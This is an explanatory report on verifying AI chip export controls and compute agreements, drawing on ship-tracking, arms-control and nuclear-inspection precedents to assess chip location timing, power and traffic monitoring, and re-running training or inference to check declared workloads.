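Stricter screening could delay honest buyers and favour large companies that can afford compliance staff. After the Super Micro charges, two US senators asked the Commerce Department to suspend licences to export Nvidia's AI chips to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia until officials had verified users in person. A few officers covering many countries would need a long time to complete these checks.

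Officials could reduce the burden by giving small orders less scrutiny. In March 2026 the US government was considering a simplified review for shipments of up to about 1,000 high-end chips, Asia Times reported. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips could then split the order among ten front companies. To catch this, officials would need to add up orders from firms that shared directors, addresses or freight companies.

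Front companies are also easy to replace. Kossek and Stewart found that new trading firms appeared soon after governments sanctioned the old ones. Researchers at the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, an advocacy group, therefore want governments to sanction the people behind these companies and stop them from forming new ones, according to ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026). These measures would be hard to enforce where local authorities won't help, and Hong Kong's government enforces only UN sanctions. The people behind a firm can also register it in someone else's name.

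A working data centre costs far more to replace than a company registration, so sellers could deliver large orders in stages, sending 100 servers and waiting until someone confirms that they are running before sending more. A front company could still disappear with the first batch, worth $40 million at an assumed $400,000 per server, but it would not receive the next one. A smuggler who wanted 1,000 servers would need to repeat the fraud ten times or build a real data centre. An honest buyer would have to wait briefly between deliveries, which would matter less if its building was unfinished.

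A proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill would require security mechanisms that could reveal whether chips had gone to countries of concern (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Such a mechanism, if it worked, could expose a diversion even when all the sales papers looked genuine.

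## How are false location reports caught, at sea and on chips?

Large ships broadcast their names and positions by radio, and sanctions enforcers have spent years working out which broadcasts are false. Engineers now want AI chips to report their locations too. A chip's report deserves no more trust than a ship's, but a verifier can time the chip's reply and calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

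### What a ship reports

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) exists mainly to prevent collisions. International rules require it on passenger ships and on cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage or more that sail between countries. A transponder takes the ship's position from a GPS receiver and broadcasts it with an identity number every few seconds while the ship is moving. Other ships, coastal stations and satellites pick up the signal, and commercial websites show the ship's position on a map.

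Nothing in an ordinary AIS message proves that it is true. The transponder doesn't sign its messages cryptographically, and the crew can enter a different name or number. Captains are also allowed to switch the transponder off when broadcasting would be dangerous, such as near pirates. A smuggler can therefore go silent, report a false position or use another ship's identity.

### Ships that go silent

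The North Korean freighter Wise Honest stopped broadcasting its position in August 2017. A photograph from March 2018 shows it at the port of Nampo, where it loaded coal that UN sanctions barred North Korea from exporting. Indonesia stopped the ship the following month with about 25,000 tonnes of coal on board. The UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions for the Security Council, described the case in its reports.

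In 2019, Gibraltar detained an Iranian tanker, the Adrian Darya 1, and then released it, saying that Iran had promised not to send the ship's oil to Syria. A few weeks later the tanker stopped broadcasting its location while near the Syrian coast, and within days a satellite photographed it just off the port of Tartus.

Photographs work only in daylight and clear weather, so analysts also use satellite radar. The satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, and a steel hull shows up as a bright spot even at night or under cloud. Analysts compare these spots with the AIS positions from the same moment. Any spot without a matching broadcast is a silent ship, though radar shows only its rough size, not its name.

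A silent ship usually keeps its navigation radar on to avoid collisions, and satellites can also locate the radar. Several satellites flying in formation record when each radar pulse arrives. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so if a pulse reaches one satellite ten millionths of a second before it reaches another, the ship is three kilometres closer to the first. A few such differences fix the ship's position.

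Good images can also show what a ship was doing. In 2024 the Open Source Centre, a British research group, and the BBC studied satellite images of a Russian oil terminal in the Far East. They counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers in about eight months, all without AIS signals. The tankers sat high in the water when they arrived and low when they left, which suggests they had loaded oil. The researchers estimated that North Korea had received more than a million barrels, at least twice what UN sanctions allowed in a year.

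### Ships that report false positions

In 2023 The New York Times reported that the tanker Cathay Phoenix was broadcasting a position off Japan while satellite images showed it at Kozmino, a Russian oil terminal. A false broadcast is harder to notice than no broadcast, because the ship stays on the map.

Some false tracks are physically impossible. A loaded tanker travels at about 28 kilometres an hour, so two positions 500 kilometres apart can't both be true if the ship sent them an hour apart. A satellite that receives an AIS message also limits where the ship could have been. From an altitude of 600 kilometres, a satellite can receive signals directly from ships up to about 2,700 kilometres from the point below it, so a reported position farther away than that is false.

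The ship's owner isn't always responsible for a false position. In June 2021, public tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but a live webcam showed both ships still in port in Odesa, about 300 kilometres away. Nobody has shown who faked the tracks.

Honest ships can also broadcast false positions when someone nearby interferes with GPS. C4ADS, a research group in Washington, reported in 2019 that it had found 9,883 suspected cases of false satellite navigation signals in Russia, Crimea and Syria since 2016, affecting 1,311 commercial ships. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Gulf. A false position is therefore a reason to look for the ship, but it doesn't prove that the crew is smuggling.

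### Ships that borrow an identity

The tanker Yuk Tung was under UN sanctions when it took on about 57,600 barrels of fuel, worth $5.7 million, from another tanker in October 2018. It was broadcasting the identity of a third ship, and UN experts could expose the lie partly because that ship was then in the Gulf of Guinea, on the other side of the world.

Smugglers can avoid this problem by using an identity that no other ship is using. *Unmasked* (C4ADS, 2021) describes at least 11 ships involved in such schemes, many of them linked to North Korea. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, issues registration numbers that are supposed to stay with a hull for life. The ships' operators tricked the agency into issuing new numbers for ships that didn't exist as described. A sanctioned ship could then broadcast a number that appeared in the official register with a clean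 history. Investigators compared photographs from before and after the change, since a ship's deck, cranes and hull are much harder to alter than its name.

### How common are false reports at sea?

Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and colleagues compared five years of satellite images with AIS data in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels, and between 21% and 30% of transport and energy vessel activity, were missing from public tracking data. Many of these vessels broke no rules, because some countries don't require AIS on smaller vessels and reception is poor in crowded waters, so an enforcer who assumed that every vessel missing from the data was smuggling would usually be wrong.

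Lists of suspect ships give a lower figure for deliberate evasion. By October 2025 the European Union had sanctioned 557 ships that it linked to Russia's "shadow fleet", which carries oil outside Western controls. Not all of these ships had faked their positions.

Someone also has to do the checking. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN Panel of Experts in March 2024, and the panel's mandate ended the following month. Eleven countries then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue its work outside the UN. In its first report, in May 2025, the team said that Russian-flagged cargo ships had carried as many as nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition from North Korea to Russia in 2024. Researchers at RUSI had already used satellite images to track some ships on this route while their transponders were off.

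In all these cases, the evidence came from something the crew did not control, such as a photograph, a radar echo or the arrival time of a signal.

### Timing a chip's reply

An AI chip is much harder to photograph than a tanker, because it sits inside a building that may hold thousands of other chips. But unlike an AIS transponder, it can sign a message with a secret key if the manufacturer has fused one into it.

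*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, would track exported chips using trusted servers in known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, as an inspector could on site, and times the reply. Because the number is random, the chip can't prepare its answer early.

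No signal can travel faster than light. If the round trip takes a time t, and c is the speed of light, the distance d between the chip and the landmark has an upper limit:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip is at most 1,500 kilometres and the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest part of mainland China, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not in mainland China.

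A reply that reaches Kuala Lumpur within about 12.7 milliseconds would rule out mainland China, since light needs that long to travel the 1,900 kilometres there and back. A data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, is about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. Light moves through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a reply from Johor would take at least 3 milliseconds. That leaves more than 9 milliseconds for indirect routes, network equipment and signing.

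A smuggler might put a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive the challenge and forward it to a chip in Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so forwarding the challenge and getting the signed reply back would take at least about 17 milliseconds. The computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer sooner only if it had the chip's key.

Delaying the reply doesn't help the smuggler either. Every extra millisecond raises the limit on the chip's possible distance from the landmark by 150 kilometres, so a delay can make the chip seem farther away but never nearer. A chip in Shenzhen therefore could not pass a test that requires a fast reply to a landmark in Malaysia, though it might pass for one in Australia if the verifier treated the delay as a measurement of distance.

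### Fast limits and slow networks

IAPS works through an example with real network times. A chip in Tokyo exchanges messages with a landmark in Osaka, and each one-way trip takes 4.665 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip can be at most 933 kilometres from Osaka. China's closest territory, near its border with Russia and North Korea, is about 960 kilometres from Osaka, so the result narrowly rules out China. If the chip were in Shanghai, about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, each trip would take 24.24 milliseconds and the limit would be 4,848 kilometres. The verifier could then no longer rule out China and would have reason to investigate.

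The Tokyo result depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. A very direct private line or a radio link might carry signals faster than the ordinary internet does, in the case of radio partly because it travels faster than light in fibre. A cautious verifier would therefore use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. The limit for the Tokyo chip then rises to about 1,400 kilometres, which includes part of north-eastern China, so the chip no longer passes.

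So the safest limit also produces the most false alarms. The think tank thought, based on its experiments with network times, that a vacuum limit might fail to verify true location reports more than half the time. The best remedy is to put landmarks closer to the chips. If a landmark in Tokyo got a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 300 kilometres of it, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

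Location is harder to verify near a border. Gdansk, in Poland, is only about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad, in Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in about two-thirds of a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad. If the chip took a full millisecond to sign the message, even one in the next room would fail. The verifier could subtract the signing time, but only if it was sure that nobody could make the chip sign faster.

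### Would GPS or an internet address work better?

GPS is far more precise than timing and can place a receiver to within about three metres, but its signals are weak and often don't reach the inside of a data centre. They are also easy to imitate. In 2013 researchers at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and its instruments raised no alarm. A smuggler who controls the building around a chip has an even easier task, because there are no other ships, landmarks or crew members to reveal the false position.

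An internet address shows which network a message seems to come from. This can help spot careless smugglers, but anyone can route traffic through another country with a commercial service. Timing the reply is much harder to fool this way because the detour adds delay.

| Method | Accuracy at best | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | About 3 metres | Signals don't reach the chip, or someone imitates them |
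| Internet address | Often the right city | Traffic passes through a computer in another country |
| Timed reply | About 30 kilometres | Someone copies the key, or a slow network makes an honest chip look distant |
| Inspector's visit | The exact building | The owner shows the inspector a replica, or moves the chip afterwards |

The accuracy of about 30 kilometres comes from an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not which of several data centres in the same city holds it. This may satisfy an exporting government, which mainly wants to know whether the chip has gone to China. Treaty inspectors checking the number of chips declared at each site would still have to visit.

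Europe's Galileo system can now digitally sign its navigation messages, which makes them harder to forge. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an outline of how to build a timing system, suggests that data centres near a sensitive border could install an antenna and use these signals as a second check. The timing test would still be needed, because a smuggler might record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another.

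### What if a chip doesn't answer?

A smuggler who can keep a chip offline doesn't need to fake its location. Timing can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but only when the chip replies. As with a ship that has switched off its transponder, a chip's silence is suspicious only if someone expected to hear from it.

The verifier therefore needs a register of which chips should reply and from where. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia. Smugglers have taken 1,000 of them, and in any month 2% of the rest don't reply because they are broken, in storage or behind a badly configured firewall. The verifier will see about 3,000 silent chips, only a third of which were smuggled. But the others will mostly be scattered over many owners, while the smuggled chips are likely to come from a few large orders. If one owner's 1,000 new chips have all been silent since delivery, the verifier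 has an obvious reason to send an inspector.

Such a check would have made the scheme prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case harder to sustain. The replicas had no working chips, so they could not have responded. The buyer could have said the servers were still in boxes, which is plausible for a few weeks but not for the seven months between the spring shipments and the government visit.

Repeated checks also reduce false alarms from slow networks. The timing outline recommends sending about 20 challenges in a row and using the fastest reply, since congestion can delay a message but nothing can make it travel faster than light. It would flag a chip only if the results stayed suspicious for hours or days.

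### Remaining weaknesses

The timing test fails if someone copies the chip's key, which Scher and Thiergart regard as the main security problem for this kind of check.

One response is to identify the chip by its physical behaviour instead. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose using small differences between individual chips as fingerprints. In small tests, they recognised previously measured chips with up to 100% accuracy. These tests don't show how well the method would work on millions of chips. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 1,000 mistakes in a million checks. A verifier would also need to know that a fake can't imitate another chip's fingerprint.

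The landmarks need protection too. Someone who took over a landmark could make it report too short a reply time, the only change that would make a distant chip seem near. Using several landmarks with different owners makes this harder. Takeovers are a bigger problem for a treaty than for export controls, because inspectors confirming that chips are at a site in a particular country need landmarks near that site, where the country's own security services can reach them.

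The most common AI chips also don't communicate with the internet directly. An ordinary processor in the same server relays their messages, so the design has to prevent that processor from producing signatures itself.

Scher and Thiergart point out that timing checks need no physical access to the chips and may reveal only their general location. A state that would refuse to let inspectors into a data centre might therefore accept a timing check.

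### Tests so far

Before anyone proposed timing methods for AI chips, network researchers had developed them, mainly to check where cloud companies stored their customers' data. The timing outline cites a 2022 study that located computers in Europe to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study that got similar results in the United States using 450. Both studies used networks whose owners made little effort to deceive anyone.

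Developers have also demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 AI chip, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This shows that an H100 can sign and return a timed challenge, but it is much weaker evidence that the system would survive a determined attack.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison of the options. It judged each method on four criteria: whether a verifier could confirm the result, how accurate the method was, how secure it was, and whether the verifier could repeat it. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) reports that only timed replies and physical inspections met all four. Video inspections, inventory software and asking owners to mail chips in for examination fell short on security.

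The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and levels of smuggling, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. But a timed reply can only indicate that something may be wrong, and an inspector has to find out what, so CSET recommends timing for routine checks and inspections for following up leads. It also warns that the limitations of location checks have received too little attention.

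Cost estimates vary with what they include. The 2024 proposal estimated that a basic system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, because a few dozen ordinary servers could act as landmarks for the whole world. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Somebody also has to keep the register up to date, add the software to the chips and pay inspectors to investigate suspicious results.

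### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own free monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), it lets customers see where their chips are, monitor their condition and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays.

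On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

The company says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. This is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, although that total includes other manufacturers' chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers may have taken more than 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times as many as the system covers. Most of the chips covered so far belong to customers who chose to install the software, which smugglers are unlikely to do. Making it compulsory should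 therefore matter more than the current total suggests.

In its announcement, Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chips covered and did not say what would happen to a provider that refused, according to Voltgrid News. The signed reports work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A verifier would have to rely on weaker evidence for an H100, even though developers used that chip to demonstrate timed replies.

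Who runs the checks also matters, because Nvidia supplies the software and wants to keep selling chips to the customers who use it. CSET recommends that an independent, government-certified organisation run the landmarks. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. If each owner had to report only on its own chips, a chip could drop out of the system the first time it changed hands.

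Honest buyers have mixed feelings about the requirement. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US export rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed their background checks. But he said the company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

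### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can change or drop its own requirement, but a law would be harder to avoid. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties support a version in the House of Representatives. The act would require exported high-performance AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether anyone has diverted them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

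The bill allows a chip's location to be verified by timed replies, an inspection of the facility or a statement from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement would be the weakest of these, because without an independent check it is no more reliable than a ship's AIS broadcast.

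The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after it becomes law to impose the requirement, and lets the department choose the mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, argues that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for, as the defendants allegedly did in the Super Micro case.

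By November 2026 lawmakers were considering adding three chip security bills, including the act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three export control bills. The main one would bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet published the final text, so it was unclear what the defence bill would require on chip location.

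### Is chip tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when they discussed the technical safeguards, the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of the interview, reports that Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

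Other evidence suggests that Nvidia considers the basic technology workable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes the company as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after Foster's interview appeared, Nvidia said it would require some of its customers to use such software.

The association may still be right that the system is untested in the way that matters most. Nvidia can make its chips answer a timed challenge, but nobody has published a large trial in which well-funded attackers tried to defeat one. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, objects more broadly that the bill doesn't fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. The strongest case for going ahead anyway is that a smuggler currently has to deceive only the occasional visitor.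 Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. Even an imperfect check would give the bureau a list of places to look.

How accurate the check has to be depends on what happens when a chip fails it. If the result is a phone call or a visit, a few false alarms are tolerable. Foster plans to propose a stricter law under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. This would make it much harder for a smuggler to profit from a silent chip. But if the system wrongly rejected one legitimate chip in a thousand, it would shut down 1,000 chips in a fleet of a million, some of which might be in the middle of a training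 run. The timing outline therefore recommends slowing or disabling chips only after thorough tests of the system's accuracy and security.

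## Can a verifier tell what equipment is being used for?

A timed reply can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is running a model for customers or training one that an agreement forbids. Arms inspectors have often dealt with equipment that has both permitted and forbidden uses. In 1990 the Soviet Union tried to keep thousands of tanks and guns from being counted under a treaty by transferring them to a different branch of its armed forces. Inspectors at enrichment plants rely less on how equipment is described and measure what it produces.

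### Army divisions join the Soviet navy

Twenty-two NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 19 November 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The day before the signing, delegates in Vienna exchanged books that listed each country's forces unit by unit, and began comparing the figures with their own governments' estimates.

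The Soviet totals looked far too low, but most of the gap had a lawful explanation. The Soviet Union had held 41,580 tanks in the area in July 1988 and now declared 20,694. American officials warned their president that 20,000 to 40,000 items of all kinds might be missing. The Soviet army had destroyed or exported some equipment and moved much more east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply, and the Soviet foreign minister had told Washington about this in October. By January 1991 US intelligence had cut its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 items.

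A dispute remained over equipment that the Soviet Union reported but refused to count. Its high command had moved three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and given other equipment to new coastal defence forces. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US commentary on the eventual settlement, puts the holdings of these two forces at 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Soviet negotiators argued that the treaty didn't cover naval forces, though the transfers had changed only which service owned the tanks.

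The treaty's wording gave this argument little support. The counting rule in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) covers all such equipment in the area, with seven exceptions for things like museum pieces and vehicles still in production, but none for naval forces. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading, and in February 1991 the US secretary of state announced that the president would not send the treaty to the Senate.

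Under a settlement of 14 June 1991, the Soviet Union kept the equipment in its naval units but promised to cut the same number of tanks, vehicles and guns from its forces in the treaty area. It had to destroy or convert 467 of the 933 tanks inside that area. Other states could demand challenge inspections of the naval units. A further 1,701 armoured personnel carriers belonging to the Soviet missile forces were left out of the count but could not exceed a fixed ceiling.

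Neither side had to admit it had misread the treaty. The settlement restored the total, so the Soviet Union no longer gained anything by moving equipment to the navy.

### Vehicles that only looked like troop carriers

Armies build command posts and tractors on the same chassis as personnel carriers, and the vehicles can be hard to tell apart from outside. The treaty classed such vehicles as "look-alikes" if they had no gun of 20 millimetres or more and no room for an infantry squad. Look-alikes didn't count towards the limits, but their owners had to declare them. *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* gives inspectors the right to have the doors or hatches opened to look inside, though the owner may cover sensitive equipment first.

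The MT-LB, a Soviet vehicle that could carry troops but mostly towed anti-tank guns, was a harder case. Negotiators agreed to treat an MT-LB as a look-alike once it had ammunition racks welded in place of the seats along one side. When it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union reported that only 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs remained unmodified. It promised to modify another 753 as part of the 1991 settlement.

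An inspector with a torch could check for seats without judging how the owner planned to use the vehicle. A workshop could cut the racks out again, but doing this to thousands of vehicles would take time and might attract attention.

### What comes out of the centrifuges

An inspector can't tell from the centrifuges alone whether a plant is meant to make reactor fuel or weapons material, because the same machines can produce both. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3–5%, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. To reach the higher level, an operator can feed partly enriched uranium back through the centrifuges or change the pipes that connect them.

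Inspectors therefore measure the uranium. They weigh the cylinders that enter and leave the plant, send samples to laboratories and wipe surfaces to collect particles. The IAEA has also developed a pipe-mounted instrument that calculates the gas's enrichment from its gamma rays and pressure.

In January 2023 inspectors made an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared it was enriching uranium to 60%. They found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. The next day they took wipe samples, which contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%. Iran said the enrichment level had fluctuated unintentionally, perhaps when it changed how the machines operated or replaced a cylinder.

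The IAEA found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium above 60%. In May it said the information Iran provided was not inconsistent with Iran's explanation for the particles, and that it had no further questions at that stage. The particles showed that the plant's output differed from Iran's declaration, regardless of the plant's stated purpose. They could not show whether the difference was deliberate, and inspectors could infer little from a few particles about how much material there was.

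### Labels and quantities

A rule that depends on a label is easy to evade by relabelling. The Soviet Union needed little more than an order to turn an army division into a naval one, and Iraq could call Al Hakam an animal feed factory. It is harder to evade a rule that depends on a measured quantity, because the cheat has to change the thing itself or interfere with the measurement.

An agreement that banned large training runs would give operators a reason to call them something else, such as "serving customers" or "scientific research". An agreement could instead limit a quantity, such as the number of operations that go into a model. But no instrument can measure this number from a finished model the way a laboratory measures the enrichment of a uranium particle. A verifier has to reconstruct it from records and measurements made while the chips were running.

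The number of operations is also less closely tied to danger than enrichment is. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a verifier could prove that a model had stayed under the limit on operations, someone would still have to show that this made the model safe.

Evidence about a site's workloads ranges from its electricity use to an exact repeat of its calculations. A state hiding a forbidden workload would try to make all of this evidence match its declaration, so verification methods will tend to perform better in cooperative tests than in practice.

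### Power draw

A power meter shows how hard a group of chips is working but reveals little else that the owner would want to keep secret. This appeals to people designing agreements between rivals.

Large training runs can have a recognisable pattern of power use, because thousands of chips calculate together and then wait together while they exchange results. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that such pauses could make a data centre's power use swing by tens of megawatts. The power use of a cluster that serves customers depends more on demand and the time of day.

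Scher and Thiergart nevertheless doubt that a verifier could reliably classify a hostile state's workloads from power use. They think classification might work if the operator briefly let the verifier see the code. The verifier could then record the power use of workloads it had identified for itself, much as the American missile inspectors recorded the neutrons from a known SS-20.

Baker and colleagues would use power mainly to estimate how much computing a site had done in total, and then compare this with the declared work. Even this is hard to do precisely. In results released in December 2024, Imran Latif, Alex Newkirk and colleagues measured an eight-chip H100 server while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The server never drew more than about 8.4 kilowatts, although its manufacturer rated it at 10.2, so a verifier who relied on the rating would conclude that a fully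 busy server was 18% idle. The researchers also found that raising the number of images the classifier processed at once from 512 to 4,096 cut the energy needed for training to a quarter, which means the same amount of energy can represent very different amounts of work.

### Traffic between chips

During training, each group of chips works on part of the data and calculates corrections to the model. The groups then combine their corrections before the next step. One full set of corrections can be as large as the model, which is about two terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Serving a model also requires heavy traffic within each group of chips that shares it, but separate groups have little need to exchange anything so large.

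A verifier could either measure only the volume of this traffic or copy its contents with a network tap. The contents are much better evidence, but they include pieces of the model and of customers' data, so the analysis would need an information barrier like those designed for warheads. The barrier would report only whether the work matched the declaration. Baker and colleagues note that network taps could work with existing chips, although the strongest versions would need new hardware beside each chip. The central step is confirming from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, which they still listed as an open research problem in 2025.

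Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the traffic by grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The group could send out text but could not exchange corrections with other groups quickly enough to train a large model. As with taking the seats out of an MT-LB, the inspector would only have to check that the equipment can't do the forbidden job.

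Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and each takes up two or three bytes. If each of the 128 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second, the group needs only two or three megabits a second to send out its text. Over an outside connection that carries 10 megabits a second, one set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model would take more than 18 days to leave the group, and a training run needs thousands of such exchanges. Such a limit requires no access to the operator's code, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build it with minor changes to existing technology. They warn that new training methods may need far less communication between sites, so the limit might have to become tighter over time.

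### Logs and saved states

If an operator commits to its records with cryptographic summaries, checkpoints are the most useful part of a training run to summarise. These are copies of the model that developers save at regular intervals so they can restart after a fault. The operator would also commit in advance to the code and to the data used between checkpoints.

The summaries reveal almost nothing about the model. Like summaries of ordinary logs, they can't show that the account was true to begin with, but they commit the operator to one detailed account before it knows which part the verifier will check.

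Baker and colleagues also consider having the chips produce the logs. Of the methods they discuss, this could have the smallest margin of error, because the hardware that did the work would also record it. But the verifier would have to trust the chips' manufacturer and might need to replace chips that were not secure enough.

### Re-running part of the work

To test a declared training run, the verifier picks a checkpoint at random and asks for it, along with the code and the next batch of data. A separate cluster repeats the training from that checkpoint. If the declaration is true, the result should match the next checkpoint.

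Suppose 10,000 chips train a model for 90 days and save a checkpoint every hour, which divides the training into 2,160 one-hour stretches. If 10% of the stretches are false and the verifier repeats 30, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false stretch. If only one stretch is false, the chance is 1.4%. A verifier with 100 equally efficient chips would need 125 days to repeat the 30 stretches.

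For serving, the verifier can repeat individual answers, which are much smaller. If it checks n randomly chosen answers and finds none false, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all the answers were false. With 300 checks, that limit is about 1%, however many answers the data centre produced.

An honest operator's computers don't always get the same result when they repeat a calculation. They round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The order can depend on how many other requests a chip is handling, and one small difference may eventually change a word in the output.

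In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published a test of this problem in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It sent the same question 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters, set to always choose the most likely next token. The model gave 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. When the researchers rewrote the software so that other requests no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the improved software took 42 seconds to do what the ordinary version did in 26.

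Other researchers have looked for checks that tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the operator and the verifier use the same random numbers to choose each token, which leaves an honest operator very few possible answers. The method could detect the secret replacement of a model with a cheaper version that stored each parameter in four bits. With 300 tokens of output, it ranked an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one more than 99.9% of the time. A second method in the paper used a compressed record of the model's internal calculations and needed only two tokens.

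*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) also keeps a compressed record of those calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's own tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the verifier used a different type of chip. Checking is faster than generating, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process many tokens at once.

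Training can also be repeated exactly, at least on a small scale. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh did this on three different types of Nvidia chip. They ran the original training at higher precision than necessary and recorded how borderline numbers were rounded, so that the repeat could round them the same way. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the model Thinking Machines Lab used.

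These results make re-running more credible than it was a few years ago, but most of the tests on model serving were designed around a company cutting costs, which is a weaker opponent than a state. Re-running also exposes the most secrets, because the model, the code and some of the data have to enter the verifier's cluster. Both sides must be sure that only a verdict can leave. Scher and Thiergart call such a mutually trusted cluster "a tall order", and in 2025 Baker and colleagues listed building one as work still to be done.

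### When training looks like serving

Training used to be easier to tell from serving, because models learned mainly from existing text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the better ones. While the model generates its attempts, the chips do the same calculations as when they serve customers.

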